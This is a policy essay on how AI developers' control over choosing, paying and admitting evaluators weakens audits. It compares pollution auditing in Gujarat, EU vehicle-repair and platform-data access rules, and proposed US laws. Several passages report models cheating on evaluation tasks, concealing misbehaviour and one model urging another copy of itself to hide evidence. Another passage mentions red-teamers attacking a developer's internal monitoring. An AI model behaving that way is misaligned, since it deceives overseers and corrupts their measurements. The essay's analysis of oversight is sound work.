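A developer can prefer a weak audit without ill will. Suppose a thorough audit would cost the developer $30 million by delaying a launch, and has a 10% chance of preventing a $1 billion accident. If the developer had to pay for the whole accident, the audit would save it $100 million on average and be well worth the delay. If the developer had to pay only $100 million and outsiders bore the rest, the audit would save it $10 million on average, less than the delay costs.

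A watch brand that guarantees its repairs is closer to the first case. Liability law could move developers in the same direction, but only if victims could prove what had harmed them and the developer could afford to pay.

### When candour pays

Suppose an auditor finds a serious fault and has to decide whether to report it plainly. Let *R* be the auditor's gain in reputation from candour, *p* the extra chance that the developer will exclude the auditor because of it, and *V* the value of future access, with *R* and *V* both in money. Candour then pays only if

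*R* > *pV*.

*R* includes the disgrace the auditor avoids by reporting a fault that would have come out later anyway. *V* includes fees, free use of models and any research that access makes possible. The inequality leaves out conscience, and many auditors would report a fault even at a loss to themselves. But if developers exclude those auditors, the auditors who keep access will tend to be less candid.

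Four common terms of an audit can each reverse the result. The figures here are invented, and each row after the first changes one term:

| Terms of the audit | *R* | *p* | *V* | *pV* | Does candour pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fee, free publication, secure access | $300,000 | 10% | $2 million | $200,000 | Yes |
| The developer pays the auditor | $300,000 | 10% | $4 million | $400,000 | No |
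| The auditor must keep its evidence confidential | $150,000 | 10% | $2 million | $200,000 | No |
| The developer reviews publications and has a 60% chance of blocking this one | $120,000 | 10% | $2 million | $200,000 | No |
| The developer can end access at will | $300,000 | 25% | $2 million | $500,000 | No |

Payment raises *V* because the auditor now has income to lose as well as access. This is true even if the current fee does not depend on the result, since the next contract might. Confidentiality lowers *R* because an auditor that cannot publish its evidence will convince fewer readers. Prior review also lowers *R*, since a blocked finding earns the auditor no public credit. Termination at will raises *p* because the developer can quietly drop a critic without giving reasons.

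Under all four terms, the auditor would weigh an expected gain of $60,000 against an expected loss of $1 million. Losing one client would hurt an auditor with several clients less, unless the others also avoid known critics.

A developer's choice of auditor can distort results even if every auditor is honest. Suppose three competent auditors each have an independent 70% chance of finding a certain fault. An auditor picked at random would miss the fault 30% of the time. If the developer instead hires all three in confidence and publishes only the most favourable report, the public sees a clean report about 66% of the time, because the fault becomes public only when all three find it.

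Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. They also want auditors to disclose financial relationships, and they want a cooling-off period for people who move between developers and auditors.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

A two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides strong evidence about companies that choose and pay their own examiners. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes the experiment, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the state's pollution regulator. Since 1996, Gujarat had required factories with a high potential to pollute to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the factory's pollution and reported to both the factory and the regulator.

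This system had formal safeguards. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for filing inaccurate reports. But plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

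The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. Duflo and colleagues randomly selected about half of them and changed four things:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. They paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough for proper measurements and a small profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
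4. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other plants kept hiring and paying their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked some of these plants without warning the auditors, which gave Duflo and colleagues independent readings for both groups.

Auditors whom the plants had hired reported that 7% of readings for airborne particles were over the legal limit. The colleges' checks put the figure at 59%. The auditors also reported a suspicious number of readings just below the limit:

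| Share of particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors' reports | Independent checks |
|---|---|---|
| Plants that hired their own auditors | 73% | 19% |
| Plants with assigned auditors | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors hired by the plants falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced false passes by about 80%. About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at plants with assigned auditors than at the others, mostly because the dirtiest plants had cut back.

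Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. The improvement held when Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems. The same firms were more truthful under the new system's incentives, so the improvement probably did not come from attracting more honest firms.

Random assignment lowered *p* in the inequality, because a plant could no longer punish a candid auditor by hiring someone else. Central payment lowered *V* by taking the auditor's fee out of the plant's control. The colleges' checks raised *R*, because an auditor who filed a false report now risked exposure.

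Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. They argue that the changes depend on each other. Higher pay without checks would leave room for bribes, and checks without random assignment would leave auditors with a reason to seek a reputation for leniency.

### How far the Gujarat results apply to AI

AI developers, like the plants, choose their examiners and often pay them, so an examiner who wants more work has the same reason to please them. The experiment also shows that certificates and limits on repeat work may not be enough. According to IAPP, a new California law requires a registry of AI auditors by 2029, but many of Gujarat's auditors filed false reports even though they were certified.

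The 29% rate of false passes in Gujarat cannot be used to estimate how often AI evaluators mislead the public. Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors, and Gujarat's audit market was unusually bad. Auditors and plants told them that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, far less than its measurements should have cost.

An AI evaluator's work is also much harder to check than a pollution reading, which has a unit and a legal limit and which a second team can repeat a few days later. METR (2026) tried to estimate how long a software task can take a person before OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completes it only half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted the model's attempts to cheat as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

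Honest evaluators could therefore disagree by a factor of more than 20. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. A bonus for matching a second team's result, like the one in Gujarat, could reward evaluators for making the same assumptions.

Random assignment would also be harder in AI evaluation. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and they wanted more of the new work than was available. AI evaluation has only a few specialised organisations, and a draw among all of them might assign virologists to test a model's hacking skills. Limiting the draw to qualified specialists would avoid this but might leave only two or three candidates.

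An assigned AI auditor would still depend on the developer's help. A pollution auditor needs about a day at the plant for each visit, but an AI evaluator may need weeks of support from the developer's engineers. A developer that resents its assigned auditor could be slow to answer questions or fix broken access without formally refusing.

Finally, plant owners in Gujarat had reason to fear an honest report. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants. An honest AI audit might change much less if nobody has the power to act on it.

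### What chosen evaluators have published

OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol before it appeared. METR writes that both sides informally understood the review as a check for confidential information, and that METR did not change any conclusions or the tone in response. METR could freely publish any part that relied only on now-public information, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

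The post was unflattering in places. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up, and reported that the model concealed misbehaviour. In incidents that OpenAI disclosed to METR, the model had tried to persuade another copy of itself to hide evidence.

METR's overall judgement was more favourable to OpenAI. It did not think the model had reached the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework, and it was reassured that OpenAI had detected and shared the misbehaviour. Both conclusions are reasonable, but they rely partly on test scores and incident reports that OpenAI supplied, so outsiders cannot fully check them.

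OpenAI required the same approval for METR's November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, according to METR, and it had also reviewed METR's report on GPT-5. In a forum comment, Sato, a METR staff member, listed what METR had redacted from the GPT-5 report: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report to OpenAI. Sato wrote that none of the redactions affected the conclusions or tone. A list like this lets readers judge how much the missing material might matter, although they still have to trust METR that the list is complete.

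In its October 2025 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks, METR (2025) commented publicly on Anthropic's redactions and found them justified on balance and accurately marked. Such public comment is a further protection, because a developer cannot easily pass off an embarrassing detail as a trade secret if an outsider who has seen it may object in public.

A more damaging finding came in May 2026, when METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its claim of very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. The claim relied partly on an internal survey about use of the model, and METR criticised the survey's sample size, wording and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Its broader argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly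 speed up research before automating it fully.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on other evidence, including its own tests. It published its original review together with an updated one that anticipated changes to Anthropic's report.

Anthropic kept working with METR afterwards. METR's updates page lists a test of Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September 2026, and further reviews of Anthropic's risk reports in October and November. OpenAI also kept working with METR after the post on GPT-5.6 Sol. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new weaknesses.

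These cases suggest that a well-known evaluator can criticise a developer without losing access, so *p* may be fairly low for METR. They are weaker evidence of how a developer would treat an obscure evaluator, or a finding that would stop a launch. METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion and did not call GPT-5.6 Sol too dangerous to release. The public record also probably omits findings that a developer blocked and evaluators that it never invited back.

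Developers could give evaluators more freedom to publish. In a survey, the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked companies which terms applied to outside evaluators' findings. The options included publication without company approval, publication after company review, and a company promise to reproduce an independent report in full. That promise is most valuable if made before anyone knows the results, because the developer then cannot publish only good news.

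### How evaluators limit their own conflicts

METR tries to keep developers' money out of its work. It states in *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no payment for evaluations. METR also cannot accept donations from employees of leading AI companies. It was previously open to such donations within limits, according to a post by METR's Elizabeth Barnes. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, so it probably has enough money to risk offending a developer.

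Refusing payment lowers *V*, but not to zero. Developers give METR free use of their models for evaluations and other research. Barnes gave this as one reason METR is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". METR can avoid the problem by testing models without the developer's involvement, as it has done with models from DeepSeek and Qwen, but this is much less useful for an unreleased closed model.

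Apollo Research says in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that it generally asks clients to pay market rates, because it wants evaluation to become a healthy industry in which evaluators earn fair pay. It refuses work if payment depends on the result, and it will not take separate grants or investments from companies it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company cannot take part in evaluating it.

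Apollo's rules remove the most obvious conflicts, but every contract still gives it more business to lose. METR relies on donations, and a donor who worries about AI might prefer alarming findings. But a donor cannot decide whether METR sees the next model, so the developer's influence is the more serious concern.

### The developers' reply

Developers can argue that good evaluation takes trust and skill, which both take time to build. OpenAI makes the case for "sustained relationships" with its assessors, and its 2025 work with the UK AI Security Institute is a good example. OpenAI describes meeting with the Institute roughly weekly for several months and building special versions of its systems in response to the Institute's results. The Institute's testers wrote more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, some of which led to fixes. A newly assigned team would probably have struggled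 to do as much in the same time.

An unskilled auditor can also mislead the public by accident. OpenAI points to one of the Institute's cyber tests, in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved a model's performance by up to 59%. An honest auditor who stopped at the lower budget could underestimate a dangerous model. An auditor can also overestimate a model. METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours, but it fell to about six after people reviewed the results and excluded the model's cheating.

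OpenAI gives evaluators advice on how to get the best performance from its models and asks them to run at least one baseline test with Codex, its own coding agent. This sets a minimum standard and leaves evaluators free to use other methods. But an auditor who used only the developer's tools and advice could easily miss the same problems the developer misses.

Keeping information secure also takes practice. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and researchers refer to unreleased models only by codename. Still, METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models, although it believes they did not reach any sensitive information. That theft and the incidents in cyber tests that OpenAI reported the same month give a developer good reason to be cautious with evaluators it does not know.

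These are good arguments for vetting evaluators and working with the same ones for several years, but they don't justify a right to block conclusions or end access at will. A long relationship makes such a right more dangerous, because an evaluator that has spent years learning a developer's systems has more to lose. Guaranteed multi-year terms would keep the benefits of experience and reduce that danger.

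Developers can also argue that concern for reputation restrains both them and their evaluators. A developer that drops a respected evaluator after a critical report invites suspicion, and an evaluator that clears a model that later causes a disaster loses credibility. METR's continued work with Anthropic fits this argument.

Concern for its reputation can restrain a developer only if outsiders learn why it refused an evaluator. They could not learn this when Anthropic reportedly withheld Mythos 5.1 from the UK AI Security Institute.

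Reputation is also a weak check on auditors when disasters are rare. If a lenient auditor clears a model that has a 1% chance each year of causing a visible disaster, the auditor has a 95% chance of avoiding exposure for five years. Its leniency may win it new clients in the meantime. In Gujarat, plants hired their own auditors, and a reputation for leniency brought in work.

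## Systems in which someone other than the maker decides on access

When concern for its reputation does not stop a company from excluding critics, a law can give the decision about access to someone else. EU law already does this for garages that need repair information and for researchers who study large online platforms. Newer European and American rules apply the idea to AI, but several leave part of the decision with the developer. For example, a developer may have to accept an audit but still be allowed to choose the auditor.

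### How independent garages get repair information

Carmakers in the EU must give independent repairers "unrestricted, standardised and non-discriminatory access" to diagnostic data, tools, software and repair instructions, according to a summary by the law firm Pinsent Masons. The duty comes from Regulation 2018/858, the EU law on approving new types of vehicle. Carmakers must supply the information in machine-readable form. They may charge a reasonable fee, but not one that deters garages that need the information only occasionally.

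Under EU competition law, a carmaker that forbids its authorised repairers to sell parts to independent garages loses the protection of an exemption for supply agreements. This is weaker than a duty to supply every garage, but it means independent garages can buy parts from authorised repairers. Watch brands closed that route with their resale bans.

Some repair information would also help a thief, such as how to program a new key or reset an immobiliser, the device that stops a car from starting without its key. For this the EU uses a scheme called SERMI, short for security-related repair and maintenance information. It relies on accreditation, which is approval by a body other than the company whose product the applicant wants to repair:

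1. A national authority confirms that an inspection company is competent to vet garages.
2. The inspection company checks that the garage is a genuine, insured business and that the employees who will handle the information have no relevant criminal record.
3. A separate trust centre issues each approved employee a digital certificate.
4. The employee uses the certificate to log in to a carmaker's website and get the information for a job.

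Approval lasts five years and works for every carmaker, so a garage doesn't have to satisfy each brand separately. The garage pays for it. A garage that the inspection company turns down can use the appeals procedure that accredited inspection companies must have.

The inspection company never needs to see the anti-theft information, which goes straight from the carmaker to the garage, so adding an outside gatekeeper creates no new copy of it. The scheme's main weakness so far has been its slow start. The EU adopted the rules in 2021, but SERMI did not begin operating until more than two years later, and then only country by country.

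### Carglass and the conditions a carmaker added

A right of access is of little use if the maker can attach its own conditions. In the leading case, Stellantis Italy, formerly FCA Italy, refused to give two German businesses, the garage chain ATU and the windscreen company Carglass, unrestricted access to vehicle data (Taylor Wessing, 2023). According to Loyens & Loeff's *European Court of Justice rules on access to vehicle data*, the carmaker required registration, a personal login to a server it chose, and a paid subscription for diagnostic tools linked to that server.

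Stellantis argued that these conditions protected cars from hackers, and cited a United Nations regulation on vehicle cybersecurity. The repairers replied that Regulation 2018/858 contained no such conditions. They also said the extra cost made it harder for them to compete with authorised repairers and would eventually raise prices for drivers.

On 5 October 2023, in case C-296/22, the Court of Justice ruled in favour of the repairers, holding that a carmaker may not make access depend on conditions that Regulation 2018/858 does not contain. The ruling covers writing data to the car as well as reading it. A windscreen fitter needs both, because a camera behind the glass may need recalibrating after the windscreen is replaced.

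Morgan Lewis' *European Court of Justice Facilitates Access to Vehicle Data* (2023) points out that the UN regulation applies "without prejudice" to regional and national laws on access to vehicles. A carmaker therefore could not use it to override such a law, which weakened the cybersecurity argument.

The Court did not explain which security measures a carmaker may still take, as Morgan Lewis notes. A year later, the industry was still asking how to reconcile the ruling with the cybersecurity rules. The drawback of the Court's approach is delay. If only the legislature can add a condition, carmakers may have to wait for an amendment before they can take a sensible new precaution, even though attackers can use a new method immediately.

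This problem would arise more often under an AI access law, because methods of attacking and stealing models change quickly. A reasonable compromise would be to let developers request new security conditions and have a regulator decide within a few weeks whether they are necessary.

### Are AI models more like cars or watches?

In *CEAHR v Commission*, the watch repairers argued that if carmakers could not keep parts from independent garages, watch brands should not be able to either. The General Court replied that the car rules simply do not apply to watches. It also accepted several differences that the European Commission had identified between the two trades. AI models do not fall neatly on either side of them:

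| The Commission's reason for treating cars differently | AI models |
|---|---|
| Cars have their own legislation | Like cars in the EU and some American states |
| Carmakers' parts can be sold directly to consumers | Like watches, except for open-weight models |
| After-sales service is more profitable and takes a larger share of consumers' spending | Like watches, since consumers do not buy audits |
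| Drivers need several repairers nearby, while a watch can go by post | Like watches for remote tests, less so for work on the developer's premises |

On this count, AI models are more like watches. But most of the reasons concern the convenience and cost of repair for the owner, which have little to do with why anyone audits an AI model. Harm to other people is a better basis for comparison. A badly repaired brake can kill a pedestrian, whereas a badly repaired watch inconveniences its owner. The General Court did not discuss this difference, and a powerful AI model is much closer to a car in this respect.

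The difference that matters most in practice is legislation. Garages won in *Carglass* because a regulation already gave them a right of access, and the Court only had to enforce it. Watch repairers had to rely on general competition law and lost. AI auditors who want the same result as the garages therefore need a legislature to give them a similar right, and an AI law that doesn't include one is not enough.

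### Who may study online platforms

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a right of this kind. It applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each EU country has a regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator, and the one in the country where the platform has its European base decides which researchers may see the platform's internal data.

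Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding. They must need the data to study risks to society or the platform's efforts to reduce those risks, be able to keep it secure, and promise to publish their results free of charge. An evaluator that sells its services, as Apollo Research does, would probably have trouble qualifying under such rules.

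Once the coordinator sends a request, the platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It may do so only on the grounds that it does not have the data, or that giving access would seriously endanger the security of its service or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must then suggest another way to meet the request, and the coordinator has 15 days to decide.

The coordinator also decides how access will work. For sensitive data, it can require researchers to run their analysis in a secure environment without taking a copy. A platform that still objects can ask for mediation and argue about how to protect a secret, but the coordinator makes the final decision.

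Researchers have been able to apply since 29 October 2025. A coordinator has 80 working days, or 16 weeks, to decide whether to send the platform a request. If the platform objects, the two 15-day periods can bring the total to about 20 weeks before researchers see any data. Many of the largest platforms have their European base in Ireland, so the Irish regulator handles a large share of the applications.

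Article 40 also gives researchers a right to data that is already public on a platform, such as posts and view counts. Platforms handle these requests themselves, and no regulator vets the researchers. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made the procedure too burdensome. In December 2025, almost two years after opening its case against X, it fined the company €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

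The contrast favours having an outsider decide on access, since platforms obstructed access even to data that anyone could view one page at a time. The comparison is imperfect because the two procedures cover different data, and problems have had less time to appear in the one run by regulators. The X case also shows that a right of access does little for a researcher whose project will be out of date before the authorities enforce it.

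### The European Commission's power to examine a model

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose AI model when the documents it has obtained are not enough to show whether the developer is complying with the Act. The Commission can also investigate a model that may pose risks across the EU, for example after a warning from its scientific panel of independent experts.

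The Commission may request access through the model's ordinary interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools", including source code. Source code is the program that trains or runs the model, and does not include the weights. An evaluator would learn fairly little from it alone about how the model behaves. The phrase "technical means and tools" could also cover activations and gradients, and a developer that disagreed would have to persuade the EU's courts.

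The Commission can appoint experts to evaluate a provider's model. They need relevant expertise and must be independent of every AI provider, not just the one that made the model. This requirement is stricter than the EU's code of practice, which largely lets developers choose their own outside evaluators, and it may exclude many of the people with the most experience.

A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the fine could reach €600 million, so refusing would be expensive even if an evaluation threatened to delay a major product. The Act requires officials and experts to protect trade secrets and source code, and the developer can challenge a fine in court.

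Before it demands access, the Commission may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards. This could save work if the developer answers fully, but slow answers could delay access.

The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026, and four months is too short to judge how well this power works. Its clearest limit is that only the Commission can use it. Companies that build products on a model can complain to the Commission about the model's developer, but a private auditor whom the developer has turned away has no right to an evaluation.

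### The audit law in Illinois

Illinois was the first American state to require outside audits of the largest AI developers. The governor signed the law on 6 July 2026, and the annual audits begin on 1 January 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a version from before final passage, covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations.

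Under that text, the developer must have an audit, but it picks the auditor and may pay it. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer can still hire a different auditor the next year, as the plants in Gujarat could.

The auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of documents that the developer publishes. The audit provisions do not name anyone to settle disagreements about what is necessary. The developer may also impose security protocols, such as restricting copying and note-taking or making the auditor work on its premises, and the list of examples is open-ended. In *Carglass*, by contrast, the Court stopped a carmaker from adding its own conditions.

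Such protocols are easier to defend for AI than for windscreens, since a leak could do far more damage. But they can still ruin an audit, because an auditor who must read 500 pages of test records without taking notes will struggle to notice that page 40 contradicts page 410.

The audit is also narrow in scope. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that auditors confirm whether companies comply with their own safety standards. Suppose a developer promises to run ten cyberattack tests before each release. An auditor can confirm that it ran all ten, but the developer will pass even if the tests were easy. Such an audit may not require any access to the model's internals.

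Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and describe and justify each redaction. DLA Piper (2026) found nothing in the law that gives a state body an explicit right to the unredacted report. The developer only has to keep the unredacted report while it deploys the model and for five years afterwards. Fewer people can therefore leak a secret, but officials may be unable to check whether a redaction protects a secret or hides something embarrassing.

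California lawmakers want to go further and station independent safety auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026). An auditor who works on site all year could notice problems that never reach a written report, but might also grow too friendly with the staff.

### The White House deadlines and the bills in Congress

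SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have promised the US government that they will hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). They also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the end of January. The promises are voluntary and set no deadline for the audits, so a company could keep its promise by signing a contract on 31 December for an audit that ends in 2028.

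A coalition of advocacy groups had already asked Congress to make audits mandatory and independent. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September 2026, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the groups wrote that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

Members of Congress have proposed three bills that would, in different ways, let someone other than the maker decide on access to AI models. None has become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

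| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines the models | Government evaluators placed inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| What a developer needs before release | To meet government safety standards | The government's approval | No binding federal safety standard to meet |

The SAFE AI Act would change the most for auditors. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally as well as before release, so they would have access to internal models that most outside evaluators never see. Because the evaluators would work for the government, a developer could not replace one who criticized it by hiring a rival firm.

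The bill's weak point is timing. Apart from emergency powers, most of it would take effect 18 months after becoming law. If Congress passed it in June 2027, most evaluations would not have to start until December 2028. Developers could release several generations of models in the meantime.

The FRONTIER Act would rely on private verifiers licensed by the government. Under the July 2026 version, as described in the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, a developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years would have to retain a verifier. The verifier could see unredacted materials and records at any time. A developer that broke these rules could face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day, a far stronger remedy than watchmakers refused parts or evaluators refused access have had.

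A verifier that found an imminent risk of catastrophe would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend the model. The first order would expire after 45 days. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. After that, the developer could go to a federal court in Washington.

This version also separates two jobs that the Illinois law combines. According to the policy newsletter Policy Gradients, an ordinary auditor would certify that a developer follows its own safety framework, while a licensed verifier would judge whether the framework is good enough. A developer that promised ten easy tests and ran them would pass the audit but could still fail verification.

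But the developer would still choose its own verifier from the licensed firms. Licensing can exclude incompetent verifiers, but it does much less to prevent leniency if developers can shop among those firms. The bill seems to have been written with this danger in mind, since it would require Congress's auditors to report every year on whether verifiers remained independent of the AI industry. Reporting the problem would not fix it, but the Secretary could do so by assigning verifiers, perhaps by a draw among those qualified for the model.

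Rep. Lori Trahan released a summary of a revised version on 19 November, according to Targeted News Service, so these details may have changed. At least the provision on state laws has changed. The July version would have stopped states from adding their own rules on outside audits, but Hashim and colleagues write that none of the three current bills overrides stronger state laws.

### Testers whom nobody invited

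All these systems admit someone to a place the public cannot enter, but another approach protects people who test a model through the same interface as any customer. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argue for this protection in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. They found that companies' rules against misuse also discourage honest research, because a researcher who tries to make a model misbehave can look just like a criminal, and the company may close the researcher's account or threaten to sue.

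"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposes two commitments by developers. Under a legal safe harbour, a developer would promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith, follow its disclosure rules and avoid causing harm. Under a technical safe harbour, it would also promise not to suspend their accounts for such work. The second promise matters because a researcher whose account is closed can lose months of work even if nobody sues.

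An attacker can also claim to be a researcher, so Longpre and colleagues suggest that developers let trusted universities or non-profits vouch for applicants, or review suspensions through a fair appeals process. Vouching is a light form of accreditation in which the voucher risks its reputation and the developer doesn't pick the tester. An appeals process leaves the final decision with the developer but requires it to give reasons.

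A later paper by Longpre and colleagues, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), adds proposals for a standard form for reporting flaws and a shared centre that would pass each report to every developer it may affect. This would be useful because a trick that works on one company's model often works on another's, so a tester who now reports a flaw to only one developer may leave others exposed.

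Uninvited testers take up little of the developer's staff time and never touch the weights, so most of the security objections to deep access do not apply. The developer also cannot easily punish them for candour, since they have no special access to lose. But they are limited to black-box access and can test a model only after its release. A safe harbour could let them find many faults that invited evaluators miss, but it would not help anyone look for a backdoor inside a closed model.

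### Who admits, who pays and who hears disputes

The systems differ most in how much of the decision the maker keeps.

| System | Who admits the outsider | Who pays the outsider's costs | Who hears disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SERMI, for car anti-theft information | An accredited inspection company | The garage | The inspection company, on appeal |
| Platform data | A national regulator | The researchers' funders | The regulator, with mediation for platforms |
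| Article 92 | The European Commission | The Commission | The EU's courts |
| Illinois audits | The developer | The developer | Nobody named in the audit provisions |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | The developer, from a list of licensed verifiers | The developer | The Commerce Department and a federal court, for emergency orders |
| Safe harbour | Nobody, or an institution that vouches for the tester | The tester | The developer, on appeal |

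Only SERMI and the platform rules give a rejected outsider a clear decision to contest. In most of the systems for AI, the developer has the formal right of challenge. That is understandable where a government can halt a product worth billions, but it doesn't help a qualified auditor whom every developer avoids. A licensing system could give auditors such a right with little extra work by requiring written reasons whenever a developer replaces its verifier.

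### The case against outside control

Outside approval can be slow. If an evaluator had to wait 16 weeks for approval of each project, as researchers may under the Digital Services Act, and tested three models a year, it would spend 48 weeks a year waiting. Many models would be on sale before it could start testing them. SERMI avoids this by approving the person once and leaving the details of each job for later. With a five-year approval, one 16-week wait would cover 15 tests, or about one week per test. An AI scheme could approve evaluators this way and then require developers to admit them within days.

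Governments may also lack the staff to run such a scheme. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises the July bill on this ground. A regulator that must license verifiers, read incident reports and judge emergencies needs people who could earn much more at the companies they oversee.

The shortage of evaluators is a related worry, but a rough calculation suggests that it is manageable. If six companies each release four major models a year, and each audit takes ten people eight weeks, the audits would require 1,920 weeks of work, or about 42 people working full time. That is far fewer than the few hundred people Brundage and colleagues count in the field. The shortage is probably of particular specialists at particular moments, such as virologists in a month when three companies launch at once. Strict independence rules would leave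 fewer evaluators available, as would separate audits for Brussels, Washington and Illinois. Governments could save much effort by accepting each other's audits.

Capture is harder to solve, because a company that can't choose its auditor may still try to influence those who write the auditor's rules. New York's legislature first passed an audit requirement much like the one in Illinois, but it disappeared during months of negotiations that industry heavily influenced, according to the NYU Stern Center. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it could make stopping a dangerous release harder than it is now.

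Companies differ on mandatory audits. OpenAI has endorsed mandatory outside reviews, as CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports, while the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* records complaints about an earlier draft's "aggressive auditing regime". A developer's support is a good reason to look closely at who would select the auditors under the version it supports. That support doesn't prove capture, since the developer may sincerely want audits or want its rivals to bear the same costs.

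Moving the choice of auditors to a regulator may achieve less than intended, because developers could capture the regulator. That risk does not make the developer's own control any better, since a developer that chooses its auditors directly already has the influence it would gain through capture. Fixed terms, published decisions and limits on moving between the regulator and the industry would make influence harder to exert and easier to notice.

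Each new institution that holds a secret can leak it. If five governments each kept a full audit report, and each had a 2% chance per year of a breach, the chance of at least one breach in a year would be 1 − 0.98⁵, or almost 10%. The risk depends more on what the institutions store than on how many take part in the decision. The SERMI inspectors approve garages without holding any anti-theft codes, and a regulator could likewise approve AI auditors without holding any weights. When the regulator needed to see the evidence behind a finding, it could read it on the developer's premises and leave the only copy there.
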